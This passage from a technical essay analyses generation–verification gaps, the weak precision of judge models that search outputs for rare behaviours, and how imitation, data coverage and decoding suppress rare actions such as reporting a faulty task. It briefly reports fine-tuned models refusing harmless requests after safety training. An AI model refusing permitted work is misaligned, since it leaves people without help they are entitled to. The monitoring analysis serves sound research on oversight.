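The training data of frontier models is secret, so for these models Davidson and colleagues used public records from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them. People write a lot about closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, less about basketball scores, and very little about winning lottery numbers. The researchers made wrong answers by changing the true ones, for example by raising or lowering a closing price by up to 2%.

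The results followed the same order as in the controlled experiment. Where coverage was thinnest, the models could neither recognise nor produce the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with more still they could do both. They could do both for share prices from earlier years than for basketball scores, and they never fully managed both for lottery numbers. Coverage is only a proxy for how often a fact appeared in training, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts.

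For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score half the time. It accepted the right score in 80% of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88%. If these errors are independent and a user asks about one right and one wrong score, the model will accept only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, it will accept both or neither.

The next table gives averages over the three kinds of record, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

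| Model | Produces right answer | Accepts right answer | Rejects wrong answer | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

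Davidson and colleagues subtract the first column from the last and conclude that the gap widens in the smaller models, which they list as distilled. GPT-5.4 nano has the widest gap, at 0.39, but this isn't a sign of useful recognition. Its recognition score is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and it produces nothing partly because it refuses many of the questions. In each family, the smallest model is much worse than the largest at both tasks.

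Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium didn't close the gap either, and production was almost unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini accepted right answers more often (0.91, up from 0.71) but rejected wrong ones less often (0.43, down from 0.54), so the change was mostly a greater tendency to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

### Why an earlier study found no gap on trivia

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion about facts. They sampled 128 answers to each question from a model, had the model score its own answers, and kept only those with high scores. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy gained by this filtering. On 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, four Qwen-2 models each gained less than one percentage point. The largest answered 41% correctly before filtering and gained at most 0.28 points.

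Song and colleagues suggested that producing and checking a fact both depend on having seen it in training, so checking adds little. Their definition of the gap also matters, though. Suppose a share $p$ of the sampled answers to one question is right, and the filter keeps right answers with probability $s$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. The share of right answers after filtering is approximately

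$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Filtering can't help if $p$ is zero, because there is no right answer to keep, or if $p$ is one, because there is nothing to improve. A model that always answered 40% of questions correctly and always gave the same wrong answer to each of the others would gain nothing from a perfect filter, yet it would have a gap of 60 points under Davidson and colleagues' definition.

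Davidson and colleagues suggest instead that the gap had already closed because the models had seen these facts often enough. This explains at most part of the result, since even the largest model got most of the questions wrong. The average gain doesn't show whether some facts were well learned and others entirely unknown, or whether the filter was poor.

In the same study, small Sudoku puzzles gave a much larger gap, but only for the largest models. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles before filtering and gained 17 points from it. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1% and gained nothing. Checking a Sudoku solution is easy in principle, but the model has to be capable of doing it.

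### Facts that models store but cannot recall

More recent measurements support Davidson and colleagues' view that factual gaps exist. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to the fact. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but the strongest models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without a reasoning step.

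Part of this difference comes from the scoring. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on every task would score 99% for encoding and 66% for knowledge, even though all the tasks were equally hard. Success on one question about a fact makes success on the others more likely, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

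Comparisons are more informative when they apply the same rule to both sides. In Gemini 3 Pro, rarity affected recall much more than encoding. The model had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and could recall 63.3% of those it had encoded. For the most-visited fifth, it had encoded 99.5% and could recall 84.6% of those.

The direction of a question had a similar effect. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. When the models chose from four answers, reversed questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models had more trouble producing these facts when the question was reversed, but they could still recognise them.

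Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. This doesn't contradict Davidson and colleagues' result, because they compared low with medium reasoning effort, while Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. The studies also tested different kinds of facts, and a person's or band's history offers more associations to work from than the closing price on a particular day.

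### When rare right answers look wrong

In these experiments, the model recognises answers that it can't yet produce, but on reasoning problems, the answers that models seldom produce can also be the ones they recognise least well. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge solutions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They defined a problem as hard if few of the models' attempts solved it. The models accepted correct solutions less often on hard problems than on easy ones, while their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty.

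Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers. Over successive rounds, a single attempt became more likely to be right, but a large batch became less likely to contain at least one right answer. They suspected the same weakness, that the models had failed to recognise right answers that were rare. Filtering of this kind could remove rare behaviour that a developer wants to keep.

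Zhou and colleagues also found that judges had more trouble detecting stronger models' errors. A student that easily rejects a small model's clumsy mistakes may therefore accept a polished reply that carries on with a faulty task.

### When production outruns understanding

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued that models can produce expert-like work without a matching ability to understand it. Their claim compares models with people. With $g$ for performance in production, $u$ for performance in understanding and $t$ for the task, they wrote it as

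$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

The condition is that a person who produces work as good as the model's would understand it better than the model does, by more than some reasonably large amount $\epsilon$. A model can meet this condition and still recognise more right answers than it produces. In West and colleagues' own image tests, accuracy was lower for generating images than for picking out the right one, although different models did the two jobs.

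"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten of them, at least one model produced better answers than people did but was worse than people at choosing the right answer from a list. Both models showed this pattern on seven. How well a model chose depended heavily on the wrong options. When choosing the right summary of a news article, GPT-4 scored 100% when the other options were about unrelated subjects and 19% when they were subtly wrong.

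These models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison is still useful because it shows how much the gap depends on how it is defined. Rodriguez and colleagues use another definition, measuring how well two sets of scores agree across all candidate answers.

| Source | What the gap compares | When there is no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Accuracy in judging supplied answers and in producing them | The two accuracies are equal |
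| Song and colleagues | Accuracy before and after the model filters its own answers | Filtering does not improve accuracy |
| West and colleagues | Understanding in a model and in people who produce equally good work | The model understands as well as those people |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Likelihood scores and yes-or-no scores for the same answers | The scores agree, even if both are wrong |

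Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that the form of the output also matters. They gave models a list of words and a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model includes wrong words or leaves out right ones. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 when the models judged each word separately, but only from 0.26 to 0.48 when they had to list all the matching words. When asked to write the rule as a short program, the same models scored about 0.99. Turning on reasoning reduced GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01.

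### Noticing that something is missing

A student that carries on with a faulty task has left something out, and models are poor at noticing omissions. Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer lists and asked models to review them. With false alarms on correct lists subtracted, the models detected 30% of wrongly added items but only 9% of missing ones, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which examines chains of reasoning about images, reports that six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had more trouble detecting omissions than any other type of error.

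This makes comparing two replies a lenient test. If only one reply reports the duplicated column, it shows the student what the other lacks. The student has to detect the fault on its own when it reviews a single reply that continues without mentioning the column.

### Why a 99% accurate judge is usually wrong about rare behaviour

Models find faults much more often when asked to look for them, as the tests with planted mathematical errors showed. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) and *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) report the same for coding requests and science questions. But a developer who searches ordinary output for a rare behaviour also needs to know how often the judge reports the behaviour when it is absent.

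Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a report of a fault. A judge flags 99% of the outputs that contain one (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of those that don't (its specificity). In a million outputs, the results would be:

| | Contains a report | Does not contain one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

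Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, so precision, the share of alarms that are right, is about 1%. The formula for filtering sampled answers gives the same result, with $p$ as the proportion of outputs that contain the behaviour, $s$ as the sensitivity and $f$ as the false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity). Chen and colleagues point out that precision falls towards zero as $p$ does, whereas researchers often test judges on sets in which half the examples are positive.

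| Proportion of outputs with the behaviour | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The judge is equally good in every row. A claim that a learner "reliably" recognises a rare behaviour is therefore incomplete without the learner's false-alarm rate and the behaviour's frequency where the learner will be used. If the behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 cases, the false-alarm rate must be about 0.01% for half the alarms to be correct, which is a hundredth of the rate in the example.

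Measured error rates can be much higher than 1%. GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of correct basketball scores and 12% of incorrect ones. If one proposed score in 10,000 were correct and these rates stayed the same, about one in 1,500 accepted scores would be correct.

A judge with 1% precision can still be useful. In the first example, it reduces the number of outputs a person must read to find 99 of the 100 reports from a million to about 10,000. Adding a second judge with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise precision to about 50%. But different models often make the same mistakes. When Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash, both accepted the same wrong share price 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If false alarms coincided that often here, the second judge would raise precision only to about 23%.

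The developer can also look where the behaviour is more common. If the teacher reports a fifth of the faults it meets, and the developer checks only the teacher's replies to faulty tasks, 96% of the replies the same judge flags will report a fault. The developer then needs another way to find the faulty tasks, such as planting the faults.

### What accuracy on balanced pairs leaves out

In a balanced-pair test, the judge gets one output with the behaviour and one without it, and has to choose between them. Because exactly one is always right, the judge never has to decide whether to flag a single output. A judge that gave every output a high score could still pass, as long as it scored the right one slightly higher.

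Suppose the judge chooses correctly in 99% of such pairs, and the developer then asks it to rank 10,000 outputs, only one of which contains the behaviour. Each of the other 9,999 has a 1% chance of ranking above that output, so on average about 100 will. The output the developer wants would typically be in the first few hundred, and the top-ranked output would usually lack the behaviour.

Increasing the number of pairs to a few thousand doesn't solve this problem. If a judge raises no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary outputs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the behaviour appears in one in 10,000 outputs, only about 3% of the judge's alarms might be right. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 ordinary outputs with no false alarms. Those outputs should come from the tasks the developer will use the judge on, because obviously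 wrong examples would make its false-alarm rate look lower than it is.

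## Why imitation loses rare actions

A student may recognise a good report of a fault and still never write one because its training transcripts contain few or no such reports. Even when they contain some, failing to learn from them makes the student's training loss only slightly higher. Decoding settings can also stop a student from producing a report it has learned to write.

### Actions missing from the demonstrations

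If a demonstrator takes an action with probability $\varepsilon$ in each of $N$ independent demonstrations, the probability that none of them contains the action is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \approx e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

If an action occurs on average once in 10,000 demonstrations, a set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. For a 95% chance of at least one example, the developer needs about $3/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, where $\varepsilon$ is the action's frequency, or about 30,000 in this case.

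| Rate of the action | Missing from 1,000 demonstrations | Missing from 10,000 | Missing from 100,000 | Demonstrations for a 95% chance of one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically never | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 3,000,000 |

Language models show some behaviours only rarely. *PosteriorBench* (2026) sampled 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and searched them for seven text patterns that stood in for unwanted behaviours. The patterns appeared at rates from one in ten to one in 100,000.

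Datasets of 10,000 demonstrations contain the 1-in-10,000 action once on average, but 37% don't contain it at all, 37% contain it exactly once and 26% contain it at least twice. A student that copied the frequencies in its data perfectly would have the right rate on average over many datasets. But a developer usually trains on one dataset, so the student's rate would be zero, about right or at least double the true rate.

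If a demonstrator has many rare behaviours, some will almost certainly be missing from its demonstrations. Suppose it has 1,000 such behaviours, each with a rate of 1 in 10,000. About 370 of them will not appear in 10,000 demonstrations. Together these make up 3.7% of what the demonstrator does, a share statisticians call the missing mass.

The formula assumes independent demonstrations, but repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. A developer might collect 10,000 transcripts by running the teacher 100 times on each of 100 tasks. If one task in 200 has a faulty instruction, there is a 61% chance that none of the 100 tasks has one, and then no transcript shows how the teacher handles a fault. A set of 10,000 different tasks would include about 50 faulty ones. Filtering can also remove the examples that do get collected. A developer who keeps only the transcripts in which the teacher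 finished the task discards every transcript in which it stopped to report a fault.

### Omission barely changes the loss

Suppose the teacher reports a fault in one task out of 10,000, and the student's probability of doing so falls from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$. The forward KL per task rises from zero to

$$10^{-4}\ln\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-8}} + 0.9999\,\ln\frac{0.9999}{0.99999999} \approx 0.0008 \text{ nats}$$

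Reports have become 10,000 times rarer, but developers usually track the average loss per token. For a 200-token reply, that average rises by 0.000004 nats, far too little to notice on a training curve.

The student that has lost the action can even score better on a held-out test. With 10,000 held-out transcripts, there is a 37% chance that none contains a report. In that case, the faithful student has the higher loss, by 0.0001 nats per transcript, because it assigns some probability to an action that never appears in the test. If the two students are otherwise identical, a developer who picks the one with the lower loss will pick the one that has lost the action.

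Forward KL is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. If the student assigns a probability of $10^{-8}$ to starting a report, its loss is 18 nats at the point where a training transcript begins one, which produces a strong correction. The other 9,999 transcripts push the probability down very weakly, and the two effects balance at $10^{-4}$. Omission must therefore have another cause, such as too few training steps, or a student too small to fit everything, for which errors on common text add more to the loss than errors on rare reports.

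With reverse KL, even never reporting adds only 0.0001 nats to the loss. When the student's probability of reporting is $10^{-8}$, a small increase in the log-odds of reporting lowers forward KL about 1,100 times as much as it lowers reverse KL. Training with reverse KL therefore has almost no effect on an action the student has nearly lost. If the teacher scores only text that the student writes, a student at that probability would also have to write about 100 million replies to get one report scored.

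Some evidence from real training is consistent with this. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA, a model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Its average confidence was 0.88 for tokens that appeared more than 100,000 times in a dataset and 0.68 for those that appeared 10 to 100 times. However, rare words are also harder to predict from context, so even a perfectly trained model would probably be less confident about them.

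### How frequency in training affects production

Fine-tuned models sometimes fail to produce a behaviour that was fairly common in their training data. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 100 models to have "rare quirks", such as prefacing every statement with a made-up time of day and weather. Each model trained on 10,000 conversations, of which 600 to 1,500 (6–15%) showed its quirk, yet some of the models showed it in 0% of their evaluation replies.

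Finding no quirk is more surprising in a larger evaluation. If a model copied a frequency of 6%, 29% of tests with 20 replies would contain no quirk, but only 0.2% of tests with 100 replies would contain none. The training frequencies also covered too narrow a range to show how production of the quirk changes with frequency.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) varied the number of safety examples in fine-tuning data. More examples reduced harmful replies, with diminishing returns, but the models also refused more harmless requests. Adding demonstrations of a rare action, such as refusal, can therefore make a student take it in situations where the demonstrator wouldn't. Small, carefully chosen sets of examples gave a better balance between preventing harmful replies and answering harmless requests.

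At the other extreme, the demonstrations contain no examples of the action. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on secure code for comparing secret tokens. They counted it as a failure when the model used an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples usually contained no failures, either before or after fine-tuning. With a few hundred thousand samples, they could show that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer but had not eliminated it.

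An action missing from the demonstrations can therefore keep part of the probability it had in the starting model. This helps a developer whose student reported faults before imitation began. It doesn't help with an action the starting model has never seen. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a search agent, a model won't invent a tool format it has never seen. The agent had to imitate examples of the format before it could produce well-formed output for reinforcement learning to grade.

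### Situations with no demonstration

When a situation never appears in the data, the learner has no record of what the demonstrator does there. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) works out how much this can reduce the learner's performance.

The analysis assumes a finite set of $|S|$ states and episodes of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step that the learner doesn't see. The learner gets $N$ independent episodes recorded from the expert. It may use a different rule for choosing actions at every step, and nothing it learns about one state carries over to another. The learner copies the frequencies of the expert's actions in states that appear in the recordings and chooses at random in all others.

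The data can't improve on that random choice, because the probability of a recorded episode doesn't depend on what the expert would have done in states the episode never reached. Two learners that agree on every recorded state therefore have the same training loss, even if they act in opposite ways everywhere else.

The bound follows in three steps:

1. A state that occurs with probability $p$ at a given step is missing from the data with probability $(1-p)^N$, so it adds $p(1-p)^N$ to the expected missing mass. This is largest when $p$ is close to $1/N$, the case in which the state is missing 37% of the time. More common states nearly always appear in the data, and rarer ones seldom matter afterwards.
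2. Adding up all the states, Rajaraman and colleagues show that the expected missing mass at each step is at most $\frac{4}{9}|S|/N$.
3. The learner can meet an unseen state at any of the $H$ steps, and a wrong action there can cost it all the remaining reward, which is at most $H$.

For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state and step, the learner's expected shortfall in reward is therefore at most

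$$\frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}$$

With 1,000 states, 20 steps and 100,000 recorded episodes, the bound on lost reward is 1.8 out of a maximum of 20. With 10,000 episodes it is 17.8, which guarantees almost nothing.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In their example, any wrong action leads to a dead end, so being able to question the expert during training doesn't help. In real tasks, an agent can often recover from a mistake. For example, an agent that totals the wrong column may notice at the next step that the result looks odd.

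If the expert acts partly at random, the bound grows only by a factor of about $\log N$. In states that the data covers, copying the recorded frequencies doesn't reduce performance on average, because the learner's errors cancel out across datasets. But this averaging doesn't help a developer who has a single dataset that happens to lack a rare choice.

### What changes when situations share parameters

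A language model's state is all the text so far, which rarely repeats exactly. There are so many states that Rajaraman and colleagues' bound exceeds the maximum reward. Language models still learn from demonstrations because what they learn from one text affects what they do with other texts.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replace the number of states with the size of a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies. They assume that the class contains the expert's policy, that the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and $R$, and that the learner minimises the log loss, which is the same as cross-entropy on the recorded actions. For an expert that doesn't act at random, the learner's shortfall is then at most

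$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 1.4% of $R$.

The formula doesn't include the length of the episode. Minimising the log loss fits whole episodes, so Foster and colleagues compare two policies by the probability that they differ anywhere in an episode. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting. A learner that stays close to the expert on the expert's episodes therefore stays equally close on its own episodes, and small errors don't compound.

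The two results are compatible. If the class contains every possible way of choosing between two actions in 1,000 states, it has $2^{1000}$ members, and the bound rises from 1.4% to 56% of $R$ because $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with the number of states. Similarly, if a policy has separate parameters for every step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with the length of the episode. Foster and colleagues' improvement depends on a class in which the expert's behaviour in one situation limits what it could do in others. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, share their parameters across steps, but this doesn't guarantee that they generalise correctly to any particular fault.

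The guarantee is also weaker when the expert acts at random. The shortfall then shrinks, in general, with $1/\sqrt{N}$ instead of $1/N$, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

The theory also does not ensure that a student keeps a rare choice. Foster and colleagues bound the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of two sets of probabilities. For the class of a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations limit this distance to 0.0034. Completely dropping an action with a probability of $10^{-4}$ produces a distance of only 0.0001, so the bound allows it. Ruling out the omission would take about 340,000 demonstrations, more than ten times as many as the developer needs for a 95% chance of at least one example.

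In Foster and colleagues' experiments, each learner had the same architecture as its expert, so the learner's policy class contained the expert's policy. The learner's shortfall didn't grow noticeably with episode length in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this growth to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer sequences. A student much smaller than its teacher may be unable to represent the teacher's policy, and the bound then needs an extra term for the mismatch.

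Robotics researchers face the same coverage problem. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low imitation error doesn't guarantee success once a robot acts on its own, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot encounters.

### When similar examples fill the gap

A learner can act correctly in a situation it has never seen if it represents that situation in the same way as one it has seen. Foster and colleagues make this precise for a policy that chooses actions from a weighted sum of $d$ features. Its error shrinks roughly as $Rd/N$, regardless of how many situations there are.

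Suppose instructions can be faulty in 1,000 ways, and the student's representation has one feature that is active whenever an instruction can't be followed as written. Examples of a few kinds of fault may then be enough to teach the student to report all of them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count this ability to handle new cases that share structure with the examples among the main advantages of imitation learning.

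This works only if the student's representation separates faulty tasks from sound ones, the similar examples show the rare action, and the student can perform that action. Running the likelihood test on several kinds of fault gives some evidence on the first condition.

The second condition often fails. A sheet with two identically named columns looks almost the same as an ordinary sheet, and the wording of the task may be the same too. Nearly all the similar examples therefore show the teacher carrying on, so a learner that generalises from them wrongly carries on as well. A missing file is easier to learn to handle because it makes the task look different from the start.

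*Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (2026) found this kind of error in robots. When a robot's policy made too little use of what its camera showed, its actions on tasks with few demonstrations were more likely to drift towards those of common tasks.

In *Multi-Stage Balanced Distillation*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) treat poor generalisation to rare subjects as a central problem of sequence distillation. They divide a fixed number of teacher queries more evenly among subjects. In one dataset with 52 subjects and 2,600 queries, an equal division gives each subject 50 examples, while random sampling would give two or three to a subject that makes up one in 1,000 of the original texts. Where the dataset has too few texts on a subject, the teacher writes new ones. They report better results on five unbalanced datasets, but their method needs labels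 for the rare subjects, and a developer may not know which rare behaviours to look for.

Learning from similar situations helps the student less when the teacher makes a rare choice at random. No feature of the task predicts such a choice, so the student can learn only its overall rate. Shared parameters let the student estimate that rate from all its tasks together, but this doesn't help if none of the transcripts contains the action.

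### How decoding hides a learned action

A student can learn the right probability for an action and still seem to lack it. Before sampling a token, the decoder can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, written $\tau$ here. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

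A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The table shows the effect on a choice between two tokens, one that begins a report and one that begins a reply that carries on.

| Learned probability of reporting | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
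| 60% | 64% | 69% | 100% |
| 20% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.0002% | 0.000001% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, a 1% option becomes about a hundred times rarer. A student that has perfectly copied a teacher that reports a fifth of all faults will report 6% of them at this temperature, and none under greedy decoding. Cutting off unlikely tokens also suppresses rare options. With a top-p setting of 0.95, the decoder keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95%, so a 1% option beside a 99% one is never sampled. *PosteriorBench* avoided both distortions by sampling at a temperature of 1 without a cut-off.

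Greedy decoding is much better at preserving behaviours that are rare only because the situations that prompt them are rare. If the student assigns a 60% probability to reporting whenever an instruction is faulty, greedy decoding produces a report every time, however rare faults are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) measured this kind of rarity, using greedy decoding to estimate how often ten open models produce excessively long or repetitive output.

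The two-token table is a simplification, because temperature acts on tokens, not whole behaviours. Suppose one token begins a report and has a probability of 20%, while ten other tokens, each with a probability of 8%, begin replies that carry on without reporting. Reporting is the less common behaviour, but its first token is the most probable one. Greedy decoding would produce a report every time, and a temperature of 0.5 would raise the rate from 20% to 38%. A developer can't correct a measured rate for temperature without knowing how the probability is spread over the possible first tokens.

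The teacher's sampling temperature also affects how often rare actions appear in its transcripts. In the two-token case, an action with a learned probability of 1% appears in about one transcript in 10,000 if the developer samples at a temperature of 0.5. A set of 10,000 transcripts then has a 36% chance of containing no example of the action, whereas at a temperature of 1 it would contain about 100.

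## When the learner cannot do what the demonstrator does

Even with plenty of demonstrations and undistorted sampling, a learner may be unable to copy its demonstrator because it lacks the demonstrator's skill or some of the information the demonstrator used. Training then moves the learner towards the behaviour it can produce that is closest to the demonstrations, which may be one nobody wants.

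### Stacking blocks

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks by demonstration. In 95% of trials, the person stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

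The developer wants the robot to stack slowly. Anyone could tell that a slow success is better than a collapse, and a simple classifier could distinguish them by checking whether the blocks are standing at the end. But the person never stacks slowly, so a slow success never matches the demonstrations, while a collapse matches one in twenty of them. Christiano claims that the best imitation is therefore to fail every time, for many natural definitions of "best". He gives three such definitions: maximising the probability that the robot does the same thing as the person, minimising the KL divergence between their behaviours, and making the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

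### Checking the claim measure by measure

Suppose the robot fails with probability $q$ and otherwise stacks slowly. The table compares the robot with the person at four values of $q$. Higher is better for the chance of a match, but the other measures are distances, so lower is better for those.

| Measure | $q$ = 0% | $q$ = 5% | $q$ = 50% | $q$ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a matching outcome | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
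| Reverse KL | infinite | infinite | infinite | 3.00 |
| Forward KL (see below) | infinite | 13.08 | 12.96 | 12.93 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Total variation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the person and the robot each make one attempt, the outcomes match only when both fail, which has a probability of $0.05q$. This probability is highest, at 5%, when the robot always fails ($q = 1$).

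Reverse KL is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. If the robot always fails, the reverse KL is $\ln(1/0.05)$, or 3.0 nats, because the person fails 5% of the time.

If the robot can never stack quickly, forward KL is infinite at every failure rate, so we can't use it to rank them. The table therefore assumes that the robot manages a quick success once in a million trials. Forward KL is then lowest when the robot fails in all the remaining trials, but only 0.15 nats lower than at a 5% failure rate. Nearly all of the 13 nats comes from the quick successes, whose contribution doesn't depend on $q$.

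The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two and averages the resulting KL divergences. If a discriminator sees the person's and the robot's trials equally often, the lowest log loss it can reach is $\ln 2$ minus this divergence. That loss is 0.10 nats if the robot always fails and 0.03 if it fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails is harder to distinguish from the person by this measure.

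Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Here it is 0.95 whenever the robot's failure rate is between 5% and 100%, and the most accurate discriminator is right 97.5% of the time. If the robot fails as often as the person, the discriminator identifies every success by its speed and has to guess about the collapses. If the robot always fails, the discriminator attributes every collapse to the robot and is wrong only about the person's failures. Christiano's claim about telling the two apart is therefore true for log loss but not for accuracy, because always failing gives the same accuracy as any other failure rate in that range.

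The squared Hellinger distance is also lowest when the robot always fails. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here, because the robot can't carry out the person's policy.

### Less extreme versions of the case

The result holds even if the person occasionally stacks slowly. Suppose they do so in one trial out of 1,000 and still fail in 5%. With the robot's chance of a quick success fixed at a negligible level, both KL divergences are lowest when its ratio of slow successes to failures matches the person's, one to fifty. The robot then fails 98% of the time. It would succeed in half its trials only if the person stacked slowly as often as they failed.

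This can happen even when the robot is sometimes able to stack quickly. Suppose it succeeds in half its quick attempts and all its slow ones. Every measure in the table, including total variation, is then best when the robot always tries to stack quickly. It succeeds in 50% of trials, although it could succeed in all of them by slowing down.

These measures treat a slow success and a quick success as completely different outcomes. A measure that treated them as similar would favour slow stacking, but someone would have to decide which differences matter. Even then, an imitation measure would normally reward the robot for copying the person's 5% failure rate, when the developer would prefer no failures.

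Whether the problem arises also depends on the source of the limitation. Christiano suggests imagining a person who operates the robot by remote control. If the robot's arm is slow, that person would also need 10 seconds, so the demonstrations would show slow stacking and the problem would disappear. The problem remains when the limitation is in the learner, for example because its network is too small to compute the person's quick movements.

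The same can happen with language models. A large teacher might spot a duplicated column without writing any working, while a small student could find it only by listing the columns one at a time. If the teacher's transcripts never contain such a list, imitation won't teach the student to write one. The student will learn to carry on past the duplicate if that is the closest it can get to the teacher's behaviour.

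In this case, the student's own likelihoods do not help identify the better behaviour. Training the robot to fail makes a collapse more likely and a slow success less likely, so both the likelihood test and a comparison with the starting model would rank the collapse higher. Identifying the better behaviour requires a separate judge, such as a trained classifier or a person. Christiano's proposed remedy of maximising a score relies on such a judge.

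### The objection that imitation learns whatever it can

The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* discusses whether many fast imitations of people could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In the comments, a participant objects to the block-stacking argument, saying that minimising the KL divergence from a human policy amounts to approximate Bayesian prediction of what the person will do next. Such a predictor could fail if it had too little data or approximated the ideal badly, but it would learn to do everything a person can do that it "can" learn. In this view, someone who simply wants the robot to solve the task wants something other than imitation.

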